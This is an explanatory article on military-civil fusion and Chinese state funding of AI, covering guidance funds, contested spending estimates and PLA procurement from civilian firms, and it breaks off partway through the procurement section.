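# Chinese and U.S. Spending on Military AI: Military-Civil Fusion, State Investment and the Arms Race Question

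## What is military-civil fusion?

Military-civil fusion (军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese Communist Party's policy of joining China's civilian and defence economies so that technology, money and people can move between them. The Party wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to use what civilian laboratories and companies develop, and it wants the defence industry to contribute to the civilian economy. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, calls this a whole-of-society approach because it includes universities and civilian industry as well as defence firms.

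AI suits such a policy because much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A program that picks out lorries in traffic footage can also pick them out in a military convoy. Party leader Xi Jinping has urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization" (智能化), the PLA's term for building AI and related technologies into how it fights.

This makes Chinese and U.S. spending on military AI hard to compare. Suppose a ministry pays a university to develop a vision model, a start-up turns the model into a product, and an army unit buys the product. Which of these payments count as military spending depends partly on how fusion works in practice, and U.S. officials and scholars of the Chinese military have disagreed sharply about that.

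### The PLA and its suppliers

The Communist Party controls the PLA through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. In December 2015 he began an overhaul of the force that observers have called the most ambitious since 1949, as Lafferty (2019) notes in *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*. The Party wants the PLA to be "basically" modernised by 2035 and "world-class" by 2049. In *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, Liao and Arostegui (2026) describe the way the PLA buys equipment as one of the obstacles to both goals.

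The PLA has bought most of its equipment from Chinese state-owned enterprises. The largest are conglomerates such as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) and the arms maker NORINCO. China copied this industry's basic design from the Soviet Union, where state factories developed and built weapons on government orders.

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the problems in China's state-owned defence industry. The state protects the conglomerates' monopolies, so they have little reason to improve. Senior officers kept buying from them out of familiarity and sometimes for bribes, even where a private firm may have had something better. Private firms also struggled to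 raise the capital that defence work demands. As a result, the PLA had little contact with the commercial technology sector, where most of the progress in fields like AI takes place. Xi has gone after corruption in the military, but on Kania and Laskai's account he has more or less given up on reforming the big state-owned enterprises, and fusion is largely an attempt to get round them.

### From Deng to Xi

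The idea long predates Xi's leadership. Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration" (军民结合, *junmin jiehe*) in 1978, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study of PLA suppliers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Deng wanted defence firms to make civilian and dual-use goods to help the civilian economy and make the firms more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion as a strategy in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of his defence policy.

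Chinese officials distinguish between "spin-off" (军转民), in which military technology goes to civilian use, and "spin-on" (民参军), in which civilian firms and their technology enter military work. Deng's policy mostly promoted spin-off, while Xi wants both. Spin-on matters most for AI because the civilian sector has the better technology.

Xi elevated the policy on 22 January 2017, when the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, put him at the head of a new central commission for "integrated military and civilian development", according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017). The commission decides and coordinates "major issues" of fusion and reports to the Politburo and its top leaders, the Politburo Standing Committee. Two days later, China Daily's *军民融合发展(jūnmín rónghé fāzhǎn)* (2017) explained the phrase to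 English readers and tied it to the Five-Year Plan for 2016–2020, which already included fusion as a strategy.

The fusion commission appears under January 2017 in the list of Xi's posts in Quartz's *China's president Xi Jinping now has a dozen titles and counting*. Some sources date its founding to February 2014, which looks like a mix-up with the Party's leading group on internet security, which Xi took over that month according to the same list. The commission first met in full on 20 June 2017, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development*. Its three vice-chairmen, including Premier Li Keqiang, all sat on the Standing Committee.

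Kania and Laskai see the body's seniority as a sign of worry rather than proof of the policy's strength. In their account, Chinese leaders had been trying to break down the same barriers for decades, progress had stalled, and they wanted someone with enough authority to force change.

### Who does what

The commission coordinates military-civil fusion, and other bodies carry it out. The state agency that oversees the defence industry, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, brings universities into defence research by designating them for "joint construction". On the military side, the Central Military Commission's departments for equipment and for science and technology often fund defence projects at university laboratories.

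Chinese universities had close ties to the military long before 2017. The best known are the "seven sons of national defence", which have long served the PLA, but Kania and Laskai count several hundred universities that take military funding, teach military students, do defence research or run dedicated laboratories. Tsinghua, perhaps China's most prestigious technical university, does classified work.

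Local governments build industrial parks and development zones, and Tianjin specialises in AI and high-performance computing. Plan and practice differ most at the local level, because Xi talks of "top-level design" but the policy reaches companies through local schemes that do not always match. Companies can also register as military suppliers, seek the relevant licences and compete for tenders, some of which the PLA has posted on public platforms since 2015.

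### The 2026–2030 plan and the missing phrase

Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, according to McFaul and colleagues, who say the reasons are unclear and consider the goals unchanged. One possible reason is that the phrase was causing China problems abroad. In May 2020 the first Trump administration made links to the "military-civil fusion strategy" a ground for refusing visas to Chinese students and researchers, and its officials cited fusion when they urged Google and Microsoft to stop working with Chinese partners. The timing fits this explanation but is only weak evidence for it.

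The newest Five-Year Plan shows the wording that has replaced "military-civil fusion". China's legislature approved the plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which describes it as a high-level document that sets priorities and guides ministries' more specific policies. In the Chinese text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, the title of the relevant chapter, chapter 56, translates roughly as "Consolidate and improve integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities" and does not include the word "fusion". The replacement is not new, since Xi used almost the same wording in his report to the Party Congress in October 2017.

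Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares the defence chapters with those of the two previous plans and treats chapter 56 as the fusion chapter under another name. Much of the chapter carries over from the earlier plans, including common military and civilian standards, shared resources, and defence requirements in the design of major infrastructure. The additions include a promise to improve "green channels" (绿色通道), which are meant to bring advanced civilian technology into military use more quickly.

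Tang sees the green channels, which are exceptional routes, as a sign that the ordinary route is still blocked. In 2019 the *PLA Daily*, the military's own newspaper, warned that civilian participation was slow or stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still trying to improve the procedures for certifying firms to take part. But Tang adds that this time the planners have paired their goals with specific regulations, and that full implementation could significantly increase the PLA's combat power.

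### Can the state compel any firm?

U.S. officials have described a much more complete fusion than this. Vice President Mike Pence said that Chinese companies, including foreign-owned ones, had to share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in January 2020 that companies and researchers must do so "under penalty of law". The investor Peter Thiel claimed that a constitutional amendment required all research done in China to go to the PLA.

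Kania and Laskai looked for the law in question and found none. Thiel probably had in mind a 2017 amendment to the constitution of the Communist Party, which is separate from China's national constitution and binds only Party members. The Party constitution lists fusion among half a dozen strategies for members to carry out. The legislature put a fusion law on its agenda as early as March 2012 and had a draft by the autumn of 2018, but the draft made little progress through 2020. Chinese experts have complained that the policy lacks a legal basis.

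What does exist is a set of broad duties:

- Article 9 of the National Defence Law of 1997 threatens legal consequences for anyone who unlawfully refuses "national defense obligations".
- Article 11 of the National Security Law of 2015 gives citizens, enterprises and other organisations a duty to safeguard national security.
- The Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law contain provisions of a similar vagueness.

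An official could interpret any of these broadly enough to demand a company's software. But none of them creates a general duty to take part in fusion or a system for transferring technology to the PLA.

Kania and Laskai acknowledge that this does not fully answer the American worry. When the Party badly wants something, it can apply pressure outside the law, and a Chinese company has much less chance than an American one of fighting back in court or in the press. A week after their brief appeared, a CNAS (2021) commentary conceded that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military.

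The disagreement is over how much the state can get by compulsion. When China's internet regulator demanded user data from Didi, the ride-hailing company, Didi first held back and then delivered the data as paper printouts. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused to give the central bank data for its credit-scoring programme. Both cases involved civilian regulators asking for data, so the parallel with military technology is loose, but they show that large companies can stall. Modern weapons are also harder to obtain by force, because each has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and officials cannot force a whole supply chain to innovate together. Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Such a low share would be very hard to explain if participation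 were compulsory.

Much of military-civil fusion also follows American models. The Central Military Commission's science and technology arm set up a "rapid-response small group" in Shenzhen to find commercial technology, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does in Silicon Valley. The PLA has run prize contests in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the AI companies Baidu and iFlytek co-organised one on machine reading for military intelligence. Chinese scholars also use the term "military-civil fusion" for the U.S. system, which they consider more advanced than China's. But Kania and Laskai point out that Chinese firms lack legal protection from the state comparable to what American firms have when they work with the Pentagon.

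The 2 percent estimate predates the current generation of AI models, and civilian participation has probably grown since. McFaul and colleagues found that most of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers in 2023 and 2024 reported no state ownership, though they could not tell whether fusion policy was the cause. Kania's (2023) testimony to a U.S. congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, still called fusion a "consequential component" of China's strategy, especially in new fields such as AI. So the policy matters more than the 2019 figure suggests. But improving incentives would produce such growth, so it does little to support the claim that the law leaves firms no choice.

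### One company and one tender

In a hypothetical case, a private company in Hangzhou has sixty engineers and a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage. An army unit publishes a tender for such a program and invites the company to bid.

No statute obliges the company to bid, whereas on Pompeo's description the tender would be a formality because the company would have to hand over the program anyway. The first obstacles to bidding come from the state. If the work counts as research or production for advanced weapons systems, the company needs a special certificate, which only around 1,000 private enterprises held in 2016. It must also meet secrecy requirements. Under the rules as Kania and Laskai described them in 2021, it could not get the necessary licences if it had a foreign investor, or one from Hong Kong or Macau. Many Chinese AI start-ups have raised money abroad, and a government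 that relied on compulsion would have no reason to exclude the ones it wanted.

McFaul and colleagues give several reasons why a qualified company might want even a small military contract. Winning a public contract can lead to others that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and gain in reputation, and margins can be higher than on the civilian market, where open competition pushes prices down. Kania and Laskai, by contrast, report that many high-tech firms stayed away because commercial work paid better. Both accounts can be true, since a small firm in a crowded market may welcome the army's money, while a market leader with customers overseas has more to lose from a visible military contract than it could earn.

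The officials' account is most plausible if the company declines and the PLA decides that only this program will do. A word from the local government or the company's own Party committee might be enough to force a transfer, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. Public tenders would not show such a transfer, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Still, the program would need retraining whenever the cameras or the targets changed, and the army would depend for that on engineers who had not wanted to supply it. Pressure might work once, but it is a poor way to keep a supplier working for ten years.

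The public evidence suggests that China brings companies into military work mainly through incentives, with coercion available for special cases. If companies join by choice, and many do not, only the payments that tie a company to military work should count as military spending, and they have to be identified one by one. There would be a case for treating all civilian AI investment in China as military potential if every Chinese company's technology already belonged to the PLA.

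### The terms of spending

The Hangzhou company could receive public money in three ways. A ministry or the PLA might fund research and development (R&D), for instance with a grant to make the program work at night, without knowing whether the result will be usable. An army unit might buy the finished program, which is procurement. Or a guidance fund, a state-backed investment fund that puts in some public capital and seeks more from other investors, might make an equity investment by buying a stake in the company. The fund could later sell the stake, possibly at a profit, and the company may well spend the investment on a civilian product.

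Published estimates often add grants, contracts and equity stakes together, and the sum means very little. If the company gets a grant of 2 million yuan, a contract of 1 million and an equity stake of 20 million, a headline could put "military AI spending" at 23 million yuan, although the army has received software worth 1 million. The amounts also cover different periods. A contract usually pays out within a year or two, while a fund's announced size covers several years and may never materialise. Kania and Laskai found signs that some fusion funds do not spend everything they raise, and that some claim to have raised more than they did.

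Estimates also depend on what counts as AI. Narrow defence AI spending covers software, models, data and computing, while broad spending adds drones and other autonomous platforms. If an army pays 100,000 dollars for a drone and 5,000 of that is for its recognition software, the narrow count is 5,000 and the broad count is 100,000, a twentyfold difference. Many datasets don't fit neatly into either category. McFaul and colleagues counted any contract that supported AI-enabled or autonomous technology, so their total included autonomous vehicles and smart manufacturing as well as language models.

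## How does the Chinese state fund AI?

The Chinese state funds AI through research grants, large national projects, laboratories, local subsidies and investment funds. Most of these channels took their present shape after December 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, decided to merge hundreds of overlapping science programmes into five "pillars". *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), written for a federally funded research institute in Washington, examines four of them: the National Natural Science Foundation, the National Key R&D Programs, the megaprojects and the guidance funds. The fifth, Bases and Talents, pays for laboratories and recruits scientists.

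Outside the four pillars, public universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of state institutes, receive steady core funding, and companies receive tax breaks and subsidies. Colvin and colleagues chose the pillars because agencies there award money through open competition, which should leave a public record. But only the Foundation and the Key R&D Programs publish enough for an outsider to review their whole portfolios. These two accounted for about a tenth of the $60 billion that central and local governments spent on non-defence R&D in 2018.

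### Research grants

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a central government agency founded in 1986, mainly funds basic research. Scientists propose projects, reviewers judge them on merit, and most of the money goes to universities and government institutes. The Foundation publishes the title, amount, recipient and topic code of each award, so outsiders can see more about its funding than about any other state funding channel. Its budget was 30.7 billion yuan ($4.6 billion) in 2018. In testimony to a U.S. congressional commission, Luong (2024) put funding for its basic research programmes at 42.8 billion yuan in 2023, and funding for the Academy of Sciences' basic research programmes at about four times as much.

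AI received a small share of the Foundation's funding in 2018. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, searched that year's grants for terms such as "machine learning" and found 1,268 worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the total, though a few of the largest had little to do with AI. Colvin and colleagues counted only grants under topic codes that fit the U.S. government's definition of AI research and found $32 million, about 1 percent. The share has probably grown, since the Foundation's AI grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018 and it announced six projects on generative AI in December 2023.

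The Foundation is the channel least suited to military work, because it funds early-stage science and publishes what it funds. But a laboratory at a university with military ties may hold both a Foundation grant and a defence contract.

Each of the National Key R&D Programs sets government targets for one field over about five years. The Ministry of Science and Technology publishes yearly guides that specify what a project must achieve, often down to the cost of a component or the speed of an algorithm. Universities, institutes and companies then bid, although the ministry can also award projects without competition. It publishes the winners and the award amounts, but not how much of their own money the winners add. In 2018, 62 programmes awarded 21.98 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) to 1,216 projects, and companies won about a fifth of the projects.

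No programme dealt only with AI, so researchers have to identify the AI projects individually. Acharya and Arnold estimated that AI received between 3 and 10 percent of the money, with robotics and "smart" infrastructure raising the upper estimate. Colvin and colleagues counted only projects whose main subject was AI and found 11, worth 162 million yuan, or 0.7 percent. The two teams examined much the same programmes but defined AI differently.

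These programmes can include military work. Acharya and Arnold describe them as addressing problems of "economic, political, and military importance", and a guide can list a better sensor as a goal without identifying who wants it.

### Megaprojects, laboratories and talent

Megaprojects are the state's most ambitious research efforts. The central government sets their goals and funds projects lasting three to five years, though applicants must often raise at least as much money from other sources. A plan for 2006–2020 set up sixteen megaprojects, including the C919 airliner and a crewed space station. The government acknowledged thirteen civilian megaprojects but released nothing about three military ones, so megaprojects have certainly funded military work that is missing from the public record.

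AI received its own megaproject in a later batch that runs to 2030. Its first call for proposals, in October 2018, offered 870 million yuan (about $130 million) for 16 research tasks. The ministry published the tasks and later the winners, but not how much each winner received. Universities or government institutes led almost all of the winning projects. The megaproject is officially civilian, but its tasks included the emergence of swarm behaviour, decisions in games with incomplete information, and precise sensing and handling by unmanned systems, all of which an army could use.

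Laboratory funding is harder to trace. The Ministry of Finance reported 8.2 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for "key laboratories and related facilities" in 2018, but Acharya and Arnold could not establish how the state distributed it. Datenna, a Dutch consultancy, collected descriptions of 230 state key laboratories, and fewer than a tenth of the descriptions used AI-related words. Talent funding is spread across older schemes, and the best-known one, the Thousand Talents recruitment programme, is outside the pillars.

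Laboratory funding can also support defence projects at universities. An outsider would struggle to tell how much of it supports military work, because core funding pays for buildings, machines and staff shared by every project in the laboratory.

### Local support and computing power

Local governments also support AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists state-backed AI laboratories and pilot zones in cities from Shanghai to Shenzhen, along with subsidised computing power for AI developers. The central government is also building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool processors from public and private data centres. Computing support is one of the hardest forms of aid to count because a company that trains its model at a discount receives public money without any grant appearing under its name.

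Computing power is also dual-use, and determining the military share would require records of who used the machines and for what, which can't be inferred from the size of the subsidy.

### How a guidance fund works

Guidance funds have the largest announced sums of any channel. They usually buy non-controlling stakes, according to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China's $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020).

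A ministry, province or city first announces a fund, stating its target size, its purpose and the share it will contribute itself. In April 2026 Guangzhou launched a 20-billion-yuan fund for AI. According to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*, the city will supply at most 35 percent, and the city and its districts together at most 40 percent. Direct local government money therefore makes up at most 8 billion of the 20 billion yuan.

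A fund manager then raises the rest, which Chinese officials call "social capital". Management companies apply for the role or are appointed, and an applicant must line up investors before the government pays in. Many of the contributors are state-owned enterprises or state banks, although the term "social capital" suggests private investors. State-owned capital supplied 82 percent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024, according to Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Beijing set up a fund of 22 billion yuan in June 2026 with nine city-owned enterprises and a district government as co-founders, according to 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金*.

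Researchers disagree about how much the sponsoring government usually contributes. Acharya and Arnold describe the government pledging a small sum and others contributing much more. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, say the government supplies most of the money. Terms vary widely between funds, and Colvin and colleagues put the central government's share in its own funds anywhere from 20 to 100 percent.

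The fund then invests, either directly in companies or in smaller funds that choose companies themselves. Guangzhou will start with three sub-funds of between 500 million and 3 billion yuan each, so the first phase will use between 1.5 billion and 9 billion of the 20 billion yuan. Beraja and colleagues found that 73 percent of the money from state funds passed through intermediate funds. This layering can lead to double counting. Wuhan's first city-level AI fund, worth 1 billion yuan, took part of its capital from Hubei province's parent fund for humanoid robots, so adding the two totals counts that part twice.

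Most funds plan to spend their capital over as long as a decade, and Beijing's new fund has a life of fifteen years. Officials often keep a say throughout, with the power to veto deals, appoint managers or insist that companies bring money back into the local economy.

The fund exits by selling its stake, for example after the company lists on a stock exchange. Colvin and colleagues explain that the state attracts other investors by accepting a cap on its own return. Suppose a city puts 400 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion, and the fund's stakes double in value to 2 billion. On equal terms, the city would receive 800 million and the other investors 1.2 billion. If the city has capped its gain at 20 percent, it receives 480 million and the others 1.52 billion, which raises their profit from 600 million to 920 million yuan.

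If the companies fail, the city loses its money along with the other investors. Acharya and Arnold say the state often bears most of the loss.

Investors also protect themselves in case they cannot sell their shares. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target such as a listing date. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. For a start-up, such a deal can be more like a loan than the "patient capital" that Chinese leaders ask for.

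A guidance fund can support military work by buying a stake in a company that supplies the PLA, and some funds exist specifically for military-civil fusion. The stake alone does not provide the PLA with any products.

### From $628 billion to $8 billion

Guidance funds explain much of the impression that China outspends everyone on AI. In 2018 Tianjin announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, and commentators compared it with annual U.S. federal spending on AI research. Colvin and colleagues object that the Tianjin money was not an annual sum, did not come from the central government, was not specifically for research and had not been spent.

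Acharya and Arnold tried to work out how much guidance funds could really have put into AI in 2018:

1. They compiled a list of major funds and picked out 48 that appeared to focus on AI or on strategic and emerging technologies. The targets of these funds added up to $628 billion.
2. Public reports suggested that Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of what they had announced. A third of $628 billion is $209 billion.
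3. They assumed that the funds invested a fifth of their capital each year, as the state's large chip fund had done. A fifth of $209 billion is about $40 billion.
4. Most of the 48 funds covered many technologies besides AI. The Foundation and the Key R&D Programs spent several percent of their money on AI, and the two researchers generously assumed that guidance funds were about twice as focused on it. A share of 5 to 20 percent gives $2 billion to $8 billion.

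The result is between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of the sum in the first step. The researchers call it an upper bound because they chose the high option for almost every assumption. Several of the 48 funds dated only from 2018 and could hardly have invested a full year's share of their capital. Shanghai's AI fund, also with a target of 100 billion yuan, began operating in August 2019 with a tenth of its money. The chip fund also invested unusually fast. If the funds invested a tenth of their capital per year, which better matches the ten-year life of a typical fund, the final range would fall to between $1 billion and $4 billion.

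The calculation also includes outside investors' money. If governments supplied 40 percent of the capital, as Guangzhou's rules now allow, their share of the $8 billion would be $3.2 billion.

Acharya and Arnold think companies spend only a fraction of guidance fund investment on research, so the result is not an estimate of R&D either. The nearest American equivalent of guidance funds is private venture capital, so a fair comparison with U.S. federal research budgets would exclude these funds.

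The AI share is the weakest part of the estimate because it is based on an analogy with research grants. The estimate is therefore more useful for ruling out very large figures than for choosing a number between $2 billion and $8 billion. Even with the calculation's generous assumptions, the total would reach $20 billion only if half of everything the 48 funds invested had gone to AI.

The gap between targets and money raised has narrowed since then. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, counted 1,741 funds in early 2020. The summary of that report by Georgetown's CSET gives the sum raised, and CSET's *In & Out of China* has the equivalent figures for 2022. Wang's figures run to the end of 2024 and leave out infrastructure partnerships, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

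| Date | Number of funds | Target (trillion yuan) | Raised or committed (trillion yuan) | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 1,741 | 11 | 4.76 | 43% |
| 2022 | 2,107 | 12.84 | 6.51 | 51% |
| End of 2024 | 2,023 | 10.39 | 6.44 | 62% |

One likely reason for the rise is that governments now create fewer funds, about 115 a year since 2019 compared with 238 a year between 2013 and 2018, so the average fund has had longer to find investors. Even the committed sums overstate the cash available, because Wang's figures count the funds' registered capital, which investors may not yet have paid in.

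### The national funds since 2024

The central government has launched or renewed three large funds since 2024. Reports on them often mix money the state has committed with money it hopes to attract.

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", has bought stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers since 2014, mostly with money from the Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in its third, in 2024. These figures are committed capital, and the third phase will probably take years to spend, since the fund had invested 81.8 billion yuan of its first phase by the end of 2017. The third phase puts more weight on AI chips and the machines that make them, but the fund supports the chip industry in general.

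In January 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It backs young companies in fields including computing, data, robots and self-driving cars. Part of its capital came from the 344 billion yuan third phase of the Big Fund, so the two totals overlap. In October 2026 the industry ministry announced that the fund had invested in "a batch of projects" (一批项目), according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). The 60 billion yuan in the headline is the fund's size, and companies will have received less than that so far.

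The newest is the national venture capital guidance fund. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and the Ministry of Finance launched it with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) less than a year after the AI fund. It finances three regional funds, around Beijing, the Yangtze delta and the Pearl River delta, each with a registered size of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan. These finance smaller funds that private venture capitalists usually run. According to Wang, the regional funds have signed more than 25 deals, in chips, quantum technology and medicine as well as AI.

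Coverage of this fund often cites a figure of one trillion yuan. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* quotes the official aim, which is to "drive nearly one trillion yuan in regional and private capital" into technology companies. Planners hope to attract this money from other investors over the fund's lifetime. The target is roughly one and a half times all equity investment in China in 2024, which came to 638.1 billion yuan.

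The state itself has committed at most 504 billion yuan of the 1,404 billion in the three headline figures (344 + 60 + 1,000). Counting the overlap between the Big Fund and the AI fund once lowers that amount. Only 60 billion yuan of the state's commitments is in a fund dedicated to AI.

### Did state funds choose well?

Beraja and colleagues provide the most detailed public account of where guidance fund money ended up. They matched lists of state funds from two commercial databases with China's company register. Because much of the money passes through other funds, they traced shareholdings through up to four layers, until they had linked more than 90 percent of it to companies that make or sell something. The data cover 1,863 state funds and 45,419 companies.

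The economists labelled a company as an AI firm if its registered description contained certain keywords. These included "big data", "automation" and "robotics" as well as "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition", and 1.4 million firms matched. State funds invested a total of $184 billion in 9,623 of these firms between 2000 and 2023. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a widely read summary from Stanford University's SCCEI, mistakenly says the money went to all 1.4 million. It also says the funds invested $912 billion over a decade. The economists' introduction says the same, but their data section gives $912 billion as the funds' total capital.

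The $184 billion is best read as state-fund investment, over more than two decades, in companies with some connection to AI. If state funds had invested all of it between 2015 and 2023, the average would be about $20 billion a year, compared with the Georgetown estimate of at most $8 billion for 2018. But investment grew over the period, so 2018 was probably below the average. The two studies also use different methods. Beraja and colleagues include the whole investment in any company whose description matches a keyword, so a maker of automated warehouse equipment could count in full, while Acharya and Arnold tried to isolate the part that went to AI.

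State funds put a slightly larger share of their investment into AI firms than private funds did, at 23 percent compared with 21 percent.

To judge the investors' choices, the economists counted the software products each company had registered. Before investment, privately backed companies had about three more products than comparable unfunded companies, while state-backed companies had about one more. State funds therefore tended to pick companies with weaker records than private investors did. By the end of 2023, state-backed companies still had about six more products than unfunded companies, after adjustment for age and earlier output, and privately backed companies had about fourteen more.

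State investment looks better when measured by growth rates. Software output grew by roughly 500 percent after state investment and by about 400 percent after private investment. Part of the difference comes from the lower starting point of state-funded companies, since a company that starts with one product needs only five more to grow by 500 percent.

The results count against the idea that state funds simply hand money to officials' friends, since companies chosen that way would be unlikely to outgrow their peers. They do not show that the money caused the growth, because fund managers may have picked companies that would have grown anyway. A count of software products also does not measure their quality or sales. Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost.

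State funds are also spread more evenly than private venture capital, which clusters in the rich coastal provinces. They are over-represented in poorer provinces relative to the number of AI firms there. Local knowledge seems to have helped, since companies with money from a state fund in their own region later produced about two more software products than companies with state money from elsewhere. Private funds had an even larger home advantage.

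### Idle capital and the case for it

There is plenty of evidence of waste. Some funds set targets that were never plausible, such as one in Hubei province that aimed to attract 1 trillion yuan, almost a third of the province's yearly output. Acharya and Arnold report that fund managers often preferred established companies or industrial parks to risky start-ups, and that large funds competing for the same few good companies could drive up prices or leave money idle.

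Investors and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the western provinces where national planners wanted them. According to Wang, many centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. RAND also criticises the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies. In the chip industry, The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* describes widespread corruption in state funds before the national AI fund was created, but argues that China has since moved to a better model, "platform state capitalism".

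Company closures are weaker evidence of trouble than some other signs. Wang cites analysts who point to the roughly 80,000 AI companies that closed or deregistered in two years. That is about 6 percent of the 1.4 million firms that Beraja and colleagues identified, an unremarkable share for young companies, though the two counts may define an AI company differently.

Defenders of the funds reply that private investors follow state money. Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both kinds of money, about 71 percent got the state's first. Private investors also seem to respond to the state's choices more than to its cash. Among firms that started with state money, those with a direct stake from a fund in their own region were 21 percentage points more likely to get private investment later than those with an indirect stake from elsewhere. The gap was larger for companies that had produced little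 software, which left private investors with less information to judge them by. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that the state passes on useful information about which firms fit its plans, but they acknowledge that private investors may also be buying political connections.

If state money reliably drew in private money, China's venture capital market should have held up better than it did. It was one and a half times the size of Europe's in 2020 but only two-thirds the size by 2024, according to Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system*. Wang reports that venture fundraising in 2024 was at its lowest in almost a decade. But foreign investors were leaving because of tension with the United States, and Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies had frightened investors at home. State funds may still have led private investors to particular companies,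 and the firm-level evidence supports only this narrower claim.

Wang offers another defence, which accepts the waste and treats investors' losses as the price of building an industry. Subsidies helped about 500 electric vehicle ventures start in China between 2015 and 2019, and about 400 later closed. The survivors had learned to build cars so cheaply that BYD overtook Tesla in 2025 as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. She sees a similar pattern in AI, where competition among near-identical language models cut the price of using them by more than 90 percent.

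The comparison is weaker for advanced AI, because U.S. export controls limit China's access to both AI chips and the machines needed to make them. RAND expects even massive state support to struggle to remove this bottleneck.

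## How does civilian AI reach the Chinese military?

The PLA can buy AI from Chinese companies or use what they have released publicly. The PLA and the state defence conglomerates post many of their tenders and contract awards online, and researchers have used these records to work out who sells AI to the Chinese military. Using free technology leaves much less of a record, which makes the PLA's use of models from the AI company DeepSeek harder to interpret.

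### Qualifying to sell

In April 2015 the PLA used its weapons procurement website for open competitive bidding for the first time. Five bidders, some military and some civilian, won orders from a batch worth about 90 million yuan ($14.5 million). The total price was well below earlier budgets, according to People's Daily Online's *PLA weaponry procurement costs 'significantly' less* (2015). A PLA procurement platform now posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Other reforms introduced pricing rules for civilian contractors and public catalogues of military equipment, which War on the Rocks describes as a way to signal what the PLA wants developed.

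A private firm that wants to work on weapons needs more than the licence and secrecy clearance that the Hangzhou company would need. *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, a 2014 Chinese policy document translated by CSET, also lists a check of the firm's quality system and a review of its fitness as an equipment contractor. Civilian and military bodies ran the four reviews separately, and the document criticizes the cumbersome procedures, long waits and high entry thresholds. It called for a simpler system by the end of 2015, but officials were still working on the certification procedures ten years later.

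The approvals a firm needs depend on how sensitive the contract is. A supplier of unclassified software may need far fewer than a company that makes missile parts.

### A purchase from tender to payment

The National University of Defense Technology's *采购项目商务和技术要求* (2025) sets out the terms of an ordinary purchase by a PLA university. The university budgeted 1.51 million yuan (about $210,000) for a machine that flips gyroscopes, to teach students in Changsha about navigation systems. The machine contains no AI, but a software firm would probably face similar terms.

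The university first limits who may bid. State-owned enterprises, public institutions and military units are eligible, as are companies that are at least three years old and not under foreign control. Owners from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan count as foreign. The university makes an exception where no Chinese product could serve instead. The ownership rule is looser than the one for weapons licences that Kania and Laskai described, under which any foreign investor disqualified a firm. A Chinese AI company with a minority American shareholder might therefore be able to sell to a PLA university but not do weapons work.

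Bidders must also have a clean record with the military. According to SecurityWeek, the PLA punishes suppliers in three steps: a private warning list, a suspension list, and a public blacklist that can carry a lifetime ban and extend to affiliated companies and executives. Public notices and company disclosures indicate at least 21 such penalties for bidding misconduct between 2021 and 2026.

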